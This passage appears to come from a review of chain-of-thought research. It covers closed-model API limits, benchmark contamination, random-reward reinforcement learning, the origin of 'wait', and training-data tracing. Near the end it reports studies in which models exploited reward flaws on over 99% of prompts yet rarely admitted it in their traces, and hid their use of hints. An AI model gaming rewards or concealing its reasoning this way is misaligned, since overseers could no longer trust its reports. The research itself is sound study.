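Anthropic is similarly restrictive with Claude Fable 5.2. Thinking is always on, and requests to turn it off or give it a fixed token budget return an error, as do requests that supply the beginning of the model's answer (prefilling). Anthropic also tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. The baseline settings in Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* don't include one for returning token probabilities. With Fable 5.1, thinking from one conversation can't be reused in another, and Anthropic encrypts the thinking blocks, so experimenters can't supply an edited trace.

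Both companies let users choose a level of reasoning effort. This helps compare more thinking with less, but it is a poor substitute for budget forcing because users still can't control exactly where the reasoning stops. Asking a closed model to begin its answer with a certain word doesn't reproduce CoT-decoding either, because it changes the prompt, and CoT-decoding is meant to show what the model does without such instructions.

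The table shows what each method needs and whether it can run on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

| Method | Access needed | Possible on these closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Repeated answers | Yes, without control of temperature |
| Budget forcing | Continuing a partly written trace | No, only a choice of effort level |
| DeepConf | Probabilities throughout the trace, and a way to stop it | No |
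| DEER | Continuing a partly written trace, and probabilities for trial answers | No |
| CoT-decoding | Probabilities for the first token and the answer, and a way to choose the first token | No |
| LYNX | Activations, which require the weights | No |
| Uno | The weights of K2-Horizon 7B or 0.9B, and the adapters | No |

Only LYNX and Uno strictly need the weights. A provider could support budget forcing, DeepConf, DEER and CoT-decoding without releasing a model, by returning probabilities and accepting partly written traces. Until OpenAI and Anthropic offer this for their strongest reasoning models, researchers who want to use these methods have to work with open-weight models.

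## What training data and checkpoints reveal about chain of thought

Nearly everything described in the last two sections requires only a model's finished weights. But the weights contain no readable record of the training text. If a model writes a correct chain of thought for a well-known problem, it may have worked out the steps or seen them before, and the trace can look the same either way. Finished weights also don't show when in training a habit such as rechecking appeared.

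### Could Qwen recite the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for contamination in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models without seeing the training data. They gave each model the first part of a benchmark question and let it continue. One MATH-500 question, about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, begins "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question about divisors.

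The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly after reading the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

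The last two sets appeared after the Qwen2.5 models. If Qwen were just good at guessing how mathematics questions end, it should have completed at least a few of these too. Some endings can be guessed when little is missing, since even Llama completed 10% of AIME 2025 when given 80% of each question.

Wu and colleagues also counted how often the continuation contained the right answer. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama answered 2.4%. The test gives strong evidence that the questions were in Qwen's training data, but not that the answers were, because a model that can recite the rest of a question can then solve it in the ordinary way. Wu and colleagues suspect that worked solutions were there too, since Qwen's responses included coherent reasoning and Python code, but they would need the data to confirm it.

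In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on other models. They found no sign of memorisation in OLMo 2 7B, but Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen3-8B is convenient for many experiments, but MATH-500 is a poor test of whether it worked out a solution or remembered it.

### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) made contamination a bigger concern by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning using different reward rules. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

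| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding attempts by coin toss produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though a coin toss rewards right and wrong attempts equally often and so should push the model in no particular direction. With Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, the spurious rewards mostly left scores unchanged or lowered them, and OLMo 2 improved significantly only with correct rewards.

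The effect on Qwen also depended on the age of the test. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues first pointed to a behavior they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python in its traces, although it can't run the code. Before training with spurious rewards, about 65% of its MATH-500 answers included code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training, the share with code rose to about 90%. But this increase can explain only part of the gain. If the two accuracies stayed the same, writing code every time would raise the overall score from 49.4% to 60.9%, an increase of 11.5 points, which is about half of what random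 rewards achieved.

In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the growth of such habits to clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability in GRPO, the training method behind DeepSeek-R1. In an example from Wu and colleagues with a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02. Since a probability can't exceed 1, clipping never limits this token's increase. Habits that are already common can therefore grow even when the rewards are random.

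Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but think it mainly amplifies memorised answers. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse. These results are consistent with contamination, but the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in other ways. They are long calculations with decimal answers, and the "correct" reward measured how close an answer was, because the model almost never got one exactly right.

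Yan and colleagues looked for memorisation inside the model. After training with incorrect rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct MATH-500 answers higher probability but got worse at predicting the questions and answers together. Llama and OLMo 2 got worse at both. Copying activations from layers up to the 20th of the retrained Qwen model into the original restored much of the improved accuracy, and scaling certain components in the middle layers up or down changed the score in either direction. However, they treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, so their experiments may have located what improved the answers without showing that it was memory.

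Some of the gain may come only from better formatting. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template lowered the Qwen base models' scores considerably, and that training largely brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the level it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and concluded that most had reported starting scores that were much too low. They compared the scores with other published figures and did not rerun every model under the same settings, so their comparison gives reason to doubt the size of the gain but doesn't provide a corrected figure.

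### Objections to the contamination account

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both clipping and contamination as the main cause. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and scores often rose when they switched it off. They also calculate that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution, but this is less persuasive because with random rewards the larger part is noise that averages out, while clipping may push consistently in one direction.

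They propose that strong models benefit because they make fewer wrong attempts that a coin toss could reward. Suppose *c* of *G* attempts at a problem are correct. Correct rewards would then give the correct attempts a total push, before scaling, of

*c*(*G* − *c*)/*G*

With 12 correct attempts out of 16, that is 3. By Chen and colleagues' own formula, random rewards lose exactly this amount on average, so the net push is zero. The argument may explain why training is less erratic for a strong model, but not where an improvement comes from.

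Their best evidence is that the distilled R1 model based on Llama 8B also improved, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, before training became unstable. It made similar gains with clipping. But Chen and colleagues note that both the Llama model it started from and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. Their other example, QwQ-32B, descends from Qwen2.5. Neither is a clean control, and nobody outside the companies can check the models' training data.

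The training method also seems to matter. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that under random rewards, GRPO and the related PPO could raise or lower scores considerably, while two other reinforcement learning methods, RLOO and REBEL, left them flat. *Mirage or Method?* instead links such surprising results to how well the model could already do the task.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to many checkpoints from throughout the training of OLMo 2 7B, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. Qwen's developers have not released such checkpoints. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 2.5%. Correct rewards raised this by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards by only 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the model scored 13.5% before reinforcement learning, and random rewards added 26.8 points on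 average, mostly because four of the eight runs reached 59% or more.

Mao and colleagues also separated the effect of the model from the effect of the attempts it learned from. They saved attempts written by each of the two checkpoints, assigned them random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on the same sets.

| Who wrote the attempts | Who trained on them | Average gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
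|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same text and rewards, so the number of correct attempts in the training set can't be the whole explanation. But the effect was unstable across twelve mid-training checkpoints, where the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three.

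Newly generated problems can't have appeared word for word in the training data, and Mao and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't explain everything. OLMo 2's mid-training data may still contain many problems of the same type, since Ai2 chose some of it for particular tasks. Researchers could count them because the data is public.

### What outsiders can infer

Outsiders can be fairly confident that Qwen2.5's training text included many questions from MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. Without the data, they can't tell whether solutions came with the questions, how often each question appeared or at what stage of training. They also can't tell how much of the gain from random rewards depended on them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, considers the cause of the gain unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings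 and models.

A test that finds no contamination is harder to interpret than one that finds some. A model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it, and later training can hide the evidence. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on test questions. One detection method at first distinguished those questions well from others, with an AUC of 0.91. After 280 steps of reinforcement learning, the method did little better than guessing, although the model's scores had gone up.

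An experimenter who has the training data can search it for the test questions. An exact search can miss translated or reworded copies, but the experimenter can look for those too. For Olmo 3's RL-Zero models, Ai2 had already removed the overlap between the reinforcement learning questions and the earlier training data. Their checkpoints are therefore better evidence than any Qwen run of what reinforcement learning adds.

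### Where the word "wait" comes from

Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step. DeepSeek's zero-RL run made "wait" and similar words several times more common, which led people to describe an "aha moment" when the model learned to question itself. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tested whether reinforcement learning introduces the word.

One study tracked how the use of "wait" changed over training. For each checkpoint, it sampled two to eight answers to MATH-500 problems, counted every spelling of the word, and divided by the number of tokens. It treated the word as nearly absent below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens. The study covers 120 models and checkpoints, including three kinds of training history: Olmo 3, with every stage released; zero-RL models whose base models lacked the word; and models fine-tuned on reasoning traces.

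| Olmo 3 7B | MATH-500 (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 35.7 | 4.03 |
| Base model, after the long-document stage | 51.2 | 4.94 |
| RL-Zero for mathematics, from the base model | 84.9 | 12.68 |
| Think, from the base model | 91.0 | 4.52 |

The word "wait" became about a hundred times as common during mid-training, before any reinforcement learning. Taken alone, this increase could be a side effect of the model getting better at solving the problems. The pretraining checkpoint solved almost none of them, so perhaps it had few occasions to reconsider a step, and any model that learned to solve them would start to write "wait".

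The zero-RL runs make that unlikely. Kou and colleagues examined 18 runs from nine Qwen2.5, Mistral and Qwen3 base models that hardly used the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 runs "wait" stayed below the threshold. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, for example, went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Its starting score was low partly because of the prompt template, but the finished model solved most problems without the word. The other expressions they looked for, such as "hmm" and "hold on", didn't replace it.

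The exception was General-Reasoner, trained from the Qwen3 4B base model, which wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 0.29 per thousand tokens, mostly in real self-corrections, and the word persisted when Kou and colleagues changed the sampling settings. The same training recipe on the 14B base model gave only 0.04 per thousand. Kou and colleagues suggest that the 4B base model already had a weak form of the habit, because Alibaba increased the share of reasoning and synthetic text late in Qwen3's pretraining. Alibaba's description does not make clear whether that text included reasoning traces. If it did, the exception would fit the general pattern. If not, reinforcement learning may have produced the word from almost nothing.

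Fine-tuning on traces had a much more consistent effect. Of 14 models whose base models lacked "wait", 13 used it regularly after fine-tuning. The other, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, tended to start sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

Decoding methods such as DEER and LYNX look for words like "wait", which they would rarely find in the output of most of these zero-RL models.

### What reinforcement learning did to it

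Olmo 3's base model already used "wait" before reinforcement learning, and across the RL-Zero checkpoints the rate rose from 4.9 per thousand tokens to 17.0 at step 1,900, then ended at about 12.4. The share of uses written as "Wait" followed by a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, as the model wrote phrases like "Wait no" and repeated the word more often. Reinforcement learning changed the rate much less in the Think model, which had already learned from example traces.

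More reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model write "wait" more often. Kou and colleagues trained the same Olmo base model with their own version of GRPO, and after 400 steps its rate of "wait" was slightly lower than at the start. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces with sentences that began with "Wait", which brought the rate to 7.52. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model never wrote the word in about 3 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Its answers had become much shorter, but the word also disappeared in a control run with a higher token limit.

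The frequency of "wait" is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned from reinforcement learning, but it can still be informative about errors. Kou and colleagues gave the Olmo models partial solutions, either correct or with one arithmetic mistake added, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

| Olmo 3 7B | "Wait" after a mistake (%) | "Wait" after correct steps (%) | *d*′ |
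|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1 | 19.9 | 0.77 |
| RL-Zero | 73.7 | 25.4 | 1.29 |

The last column measures how well the word distinguishes the two cases:

*d*′ = z(rate after a mistake) − z(rate after correct steps)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 0 would mean that the word doesn't distinguish mistakes from correct steps. RL-Zero became better at reacting to mistakes, but it also expressed doubt about correct steps more often. A program that treats "wait" as a sign of doubt would need separate calibration for each checkpoint.

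### Why a date is not a cause

The Olmo checkpoints show that the model began using "wait" during mid-training, but not which text caused it. The reasoning traces in that stage are the obvious candidates because they contain the kind of self-correction that the model later produced, and fine-tuning on traces had the same effect in other models. But mid-training also included mathematics problems, code and instruction data. The word could have come from a small part of the traces, or it might have required both the traces and the mathematics problems.

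Kou and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons show at which training stage the change occurred, but not which examples caused it. An experimenter could start from Olmo's last pretraining checkpoint and repeat mid-training with other text in place of the reasoning traces. If "wait" stayed rare, the traces were necessary for the change. A second run could keep the traces but delete the sentences that contain "wait". Using Ai2's smaller sample of the mid-training data would take much less compute than repeating the full stage, although a short run may not reproduce every effect of the long one.

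### Matching passages with OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace searches a model's training data for passages that also appear in its output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a version for OLMo 2 32B that covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining to the final stages. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest passages in the response that occur word for word in the training data. A passage can't run across the end of a sentence.
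2. Keep the most distinctive ones. The program multiplies together the frequencies of a passage's tokens, so long passages with rare words get the lowest scores, and it keeps one passage for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how many important words they share with the question and response.

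The index makes the first step fast. It has trillions of entries, one for each position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The program looks up where a piece of the response would fall in that order. The longest match must be one of the two neighbouring entries, so one search is enough. Responses of about 450 tokens took 4.5 seconds on average.

In one example, OLMo 2 correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME. Its trace included a line calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things out of 10, and OLMoTrace found the same line in the data from the final stages of training. The model may have learned the line there, but the formula is in many textbooks, and a model that understood it would write the same thing. For the apples problem, "23 − 20 = 3" very probably appears somewhere in 4.6 trillion tokens, but a match wouldn't show how the model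 did the subtraction. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output.

A missing match doesn't rule out influence either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it fell far behind a rival method because each new name broke up the match. It could miss the source of a chain of thought in the same way if the model learned a solution and reused it with different numbers.

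*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to OLMo 2 32B's answers to moral questions and found little copying overall. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning and about 1% were in its decisions. The reasoning is much longer than the decisions, so this doesn't show that the model was more likely to copy while reasoning. Ai2 has since made the tool available for Olmo 3 Think, as the software developer Simon Willison noted, so readers can also run it on long traces.

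### Which kinds of text support reasoning

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), a group led by researchers at Georgia Tech, tried to estimate the influence of training text instead of looking for copies. They used Olmo 3 7B and its pretraining data. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) explains that they needed a fully open model because the method only makes sense if the model trained on the documents.

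The method compares the gradient of a training document with that of a benchmark question. A gradient here is the direction in which training on a text would push the model's weights. The document probably supports the model's answer if the two gradients point in similar directions, and works against it if they point in opposite directions. The estimates for single documents were too noisy to interpret, so Matlin and colleagues sorted the data into 576 categories (24 topics by 24 formats) and averaged the results in each. They sampled 5.68 million of about 1.26 billion documents, and the project still took about 37,000 GPU hours.

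They compared SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about people's feelings and intentions, with ARC-Challenge science questions and two parts of MMLU. SocialIQA benefited from different text than the other three tests did. Influence across the 576 categories correlated at 0.76–0.86 among those three, but at only 0.06–0.22 between each of them and SocialIQA. Stories and dialogue generally helped most with SocialIQA. Its most helpful category was customer-support text about literature, which hurt performance on the other three.

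To check that these estimates reflected real causes, they made the model "unlearn" the most influential documents on a topic and compared the damage with the damage from unlearning random documents on the same topic. They did this 72 times for each test.

| Test | Median extra loss of accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
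| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The method found text that affects social reasoning, although the effect was small. It failed on ARC-Challenge, where unlearning random documents did slightly more harm than unlearning the ones it selected. The results also apply to groups of documents and don't identify any single document as a cause.

The study is about reasoning in a broader sense than chain of thought. All four tests are multiple-choice, and the researchers calculated the gradients from the questions alone, without written traces. In Kurtulush's experiment, models answered ARC-Challenge questions almost equally well with and without a chain of thought. The analysis also covers pretraining data, whereas the habit of writing "wait" appeared in mid-training. The same method might work on the mid-training data, using traces instead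 of questions, but gradients for long traces would probably be even noisier.

### How far back the record goes

Most of the evidence from training histories comes from one developer, Ai2. Kou, Mao and Matlin and their colleagues all relied mainly on its Olmo models. Mao and colleagues found a broadly similar order of events in Olmo 3 7B, but SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, never reached the point where random rewards helped much. Matlin and colleagues are repeating their analysis on two other open models, Comma 7B and DCLM 7B.

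Each history also usually comes from a single training run. Kou and colleagues' error margins cover the randomness in sampling answers, but not the variation from retraining Olmo 3 with the data in a different order. The jump from 0.04 to 4.03 would very probably appear again after retraining, but the later rise from 4.03 to 4.94 might not. Ai2's Olmicro suite has five models, ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with a shared recipe and checkpoints from throughout training. Researchers with modest budgets could start several runs from the same checkpoint and see how much the results vary, if models this small reason well enough.

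Even with complete training data, researchers can't trace every behavior to its origin, because other developers' models wrote some of that data. QwQ-32B, one of the models used to generate Olmo 3 Think's example traces, produces "wait" 4.42 times per thousand tokens. The Qwen2.5 base model it was built on almost never does, so the habit must have come from Alibaba's later training, for which the data has not been released.

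## Why many studies use closed models, and what those studies can show

Closed models rule out many chain-of-thought experiments. Many researchers use them anyway, although the share of papers that rely on them has been falling.

### How many papers use closed models

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched the full text of 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. A classifier then used the surrounding text to label whether the researchers had used a model or only mentioned it, and in tests it matched the reference labels 89% of the time. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that were classified as using a model. About 40% used a single family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, and the rest used two or more.

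Papers that use a single model family are a better guide to what researchers prefer, because papers with several families are often designed to compare models. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of single-family papers used an open-weight family, while GPT, Gemini and Claude together accounted for 54.4%. GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%, and Qwen's reached 22.0%. Among papers with several families, 87.2% included at least one with open weights. Across both groups, about 72% of the 2026 papers used an open-weight family.

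Papers from Chinese institutions were more likely to use open-weight models. After allowing for date and field, their odds of using an open-weight family were 2.23 times those of papers with no apparent link to China. If a paper without such a link had a 30% chance of using one, a similar paper from a Chinese institution would have a chance of about 49%. The difference came from Chinese models. In 2026, the adjusted probability of using a Chinese model was 37.1% for papers from Chinese institutions and 9.2% for papers with no apparent link to China. For other open-weight models, the probabilities were 15.0% and 18.5%, respectively.

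Dunivin therefore doubts that researchers choose open-weight models for their openness, since that motive should also have favored Llama and Mistral. This seems right, but the study can't separate the effects of price, performance, language and institutional support. The odds ratio is also based on incomplete data, since only 39.5% of the single-family Qwen papers from 2026 had a known country for the first or last author. Among the papers with enough data for this analysis, the open-weight share in 2026 was 35.8%, not 44.0%.

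Two earlier counts seem to contradict each other. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, found that 78% of the models that scientists had adopted since 2019 were open. Xu, Ding and Bu (2025), in *Position*, searched titles and abstracts on arXiv and found 2,982 papers that named only closed models, 2,283 that named only open ones and 933 that named both.

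| Count | Kind of model | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunivin | Language models | 2023 to June 2026 | Use, from the full text | 44.0% of single-family papers in 2026 used open weights |
| Trišović and colleagues | All foundation models | 2019 to 2024 | Use or fine-tuning, from the text around citations | 78% of adopted models were open |
| Xu and colleagues | Language models | 2019 to June 2024 | Names in titles and abstracts | 63% of papers named a closed model, 52% an open one |

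The counts differ mainly because they measure different things. Trišović and colleagues included every kind of foundation model, meaning a large pretrained model that others can adapt to many tasks. Language models made up only 25% of the use. Vision models, which analyse images, made up 62%, and popular ones such as ResNet are small and free to download. Closed models were also catching up, with their use growing by 423% a year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 24% for open models.

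Xu and colleagues counted mentions in abstracts, so an abstract that names GPT-4 only as a competing model counts as much as one that reports an experiment on it. A paper that used GPT-4 to label data may not name it in the abstract. The period they studied also ended before the release of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

Dunivin's count is the most useful of the three for language models, but it covers every research use, from labelling survey answers to testing reasoning, so the share for chain-of-thought studies could be quite different. None of the counts gives a figure for fully open models, but Dunivin's data give a rough upper limit. Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek, Gemma, Mistral, gpt-oss and Kimi are not fully open, and all other open-weight families together appeared in 7.0% of single-family papers in 2026. Fully open models such as Olmo, Pythia, Apertus and the K2 models can't together account for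 more than that.

### Why researchers choose them

When the field began, only closed models reasoned well enough to be interesting, as Wei and colleagues showed by comparing Codex with the downloadable UL2. Xu and colleagues think closed models drew more attention after the release of ChatGPT because they performed better and were easy to reach through a website or API. Papers on computing and society or human-computer interaction tended to use closed models, while machine learning papers tended to use models whose weights the researchers could change.

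Researchers who use closed models also don't need their own hardware to run them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. The weights of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, take up about 1.56 TB, and Mozilla's recommended setup has at least 64 accelerator chips. On a general index of ability, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below it.

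Researchers can also use open-weight models through online services, as Young did, which weakens this reason. Cost doesn't favor closed models either. On one test of programming tasks in Mozilla's report, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored about four points lower than Claude Opus 4.8 and cost less than a fifth as much. Experimenters need a lot of hardware only when they record or change the activations of a very large model, which closed models don't allow at all.

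Researchers also study closed models because people use them. Someone who wants to know how the public responds to a chatbot's explanations has to study products like ChatGPT, even if their developers withhold information about them. This would be true even if open-weight models were just as good.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public closed ones. The lag is the time since a public closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323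 points and was 177 days behind.

By this definition, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind those models could be longer.

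Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. A comparison on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Contamination and tuning models to the tests can inflate public scores, so the gap on private tests may be closer to the true difference in ability.

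These lags apply to the largest open-weight models, which few laboratories can run. Models that run on one GPU are further behind, and those that also come with their training data are probably further behind still. But a lag of several months matters mostly for studying what the newest models can do. Models that fit on one GPU already reason well enough to test whether a written step produces an answer.

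### Two studies of faithfulness

Much of what researchers believe about faithfulness began with studies of closed models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of difficult question. In one test, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always A. In another, the user suggested an answer and asked what the model thought. When these cues pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points.

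The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that had followed the cue, and only one mentioned the cue. The true rate of mentioning it in such explanations was very likely below 1.5%. The explanations usually gave arguments for the wrong answer, as if the models had reached it by reasoning.

Another test used short stories about two people, with weak evidence pointing to one of them. The researchers then changed the stories so that the evidence pointed to the other person. A model that relied on the evidence should have changed its answer, but the models often cited the evidence when it fitted a social stereotype and explained it away when it didn't.

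Researchers outside the companies could repeat these tests while the models were available, but they couldn't find out why the models behaved this way. GPT-3.5 had been trained on people's preferences between outputs, and that training might have rewarded agreeable or confident explanations. To check, researchers would have needed the preference data, or versions of the model from before and after the preference training. They also couldn't use a probe to test whether a model's activations already indicated, before it wrote the first step, that it would give the suggested answer.

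In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran the hint test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six kinds of hint. Claude's traces mentioned using the hint 25% of the time, and R1's did so 39% of the time. For hints involving something improper, such as information from unauthorised access, the rates were 20% and 29%.

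A model can also switch to the hinted answer by luck, and the researchers corrected for this. Suppose 100 questions have four options each, and the model first chooses something other than the hinted answer. With the hint, 40 of its answers switch to the hinted option and 10 switch to one of the remaining two. Each of those two options attracted about 5 answers by chance, so about 5 of the 40 switches probably had nothing to do with the hint. If 14 traces acknowledge the hint, the corrected rate is 14/35, or 40%, not 14/40, or 35%. (These numbers are invented.)

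Chen, Benton and colleagues also trained models themselves. Reinforcement learning on correct answers at first made traces more faithful, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on the harder GPQA. They then built six training environments, each with a flaw that let a model earn rewards for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of its traces.

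Outsiders can check some of these results much more fully than others. Anyone with enough hardware can download R1, repeat the hint test, and then replace activations or edit the traces. With Claude, outsiders could repeat only the hint test, and only while Anthropic offered the model. They couldn't check the training experiments, because those used Anthropic's own models. The finding that reinforcement learning stops improving faithfulness is probably the paper's most important for developers, and among the hardest for anyone else to confirm. Someone could try a similar experiment on Olmo 3, but any difference in the result might come from the change of model.

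### Hidden traces, silent updates and withdrawn models

Outsiders often can't repeat even the hint test on newer closed models, because they never see the full trace. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the trace, partly to protect its commercial advantage. Four months later, DeepSeek-R1 powered the first consumer chatbot to show the full chain of thought, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Anthropic returned the full thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made that half of the hint study possible, but switched to summaries with Claude 4 in 2025. Unlike with its closed models, OpenAI describes full access to the chain of thought as a feature of its open-weight gpt-oss models.

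A summary is a poor substitute for a trace because it can omit what an experimenter wants to measure. In the apples problem, a model might write "23 − 20 = 4" and then correct the 4 to 3. A reasonable summary could be that the model subtracted 20 from 23 and then added 6. An experimenter who searched that summary for corrections, or for the word "wait", would find none.

Summaries also make the hint test ambiguous. Suppose 40% of summaries mention the hint. The true rate in the traces is 40% if the summaries keep every mention, but 80% if they drop half of them. The experimenter can't tell which is the case without some of the original traces. Summaries could drop many mentions, since Young found that final answers mentioned the hint far less often than the traces did.

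A closed model can also change while keeping its name. In the best-known example, Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested whether models could recognise prime numbers, and found that the results of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%. GPT-4 did worse in June partly because it no longer followed the instruction to think step by step. A researcher who measured its CoT gain in both months could have missed this and wrongly concluded that chain of thought no longer helped.

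A provider can give each version of a model a dated name, which lets researchers keep using the same version until the provider withdraws it. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI announced that it would shut off access to Codex within days. Researchers had used Codex in early work on chains of thought and on voting among traces. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, estimated that about a hundred papers had used it. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers continue using the model if it approved their applications.

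After a model is withdrawn, anyone can still reread its published traces and apply a new classifier to them. But researchers who relied on public access can't run new experiments on the model, such as removing a reasoning step to see what it would have answered.

### Do closed models undermine scientific inference?

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, think these problems make closed models unsuitable for most research on language models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

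1. A scientific claim about a model has to say something about its later behavior, and ideally about other models too.
2. The model's name must therefore refer to something that stays the same. Providers change and withdraw closed models, and outsiders can't verify that two runs used the same one. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem.
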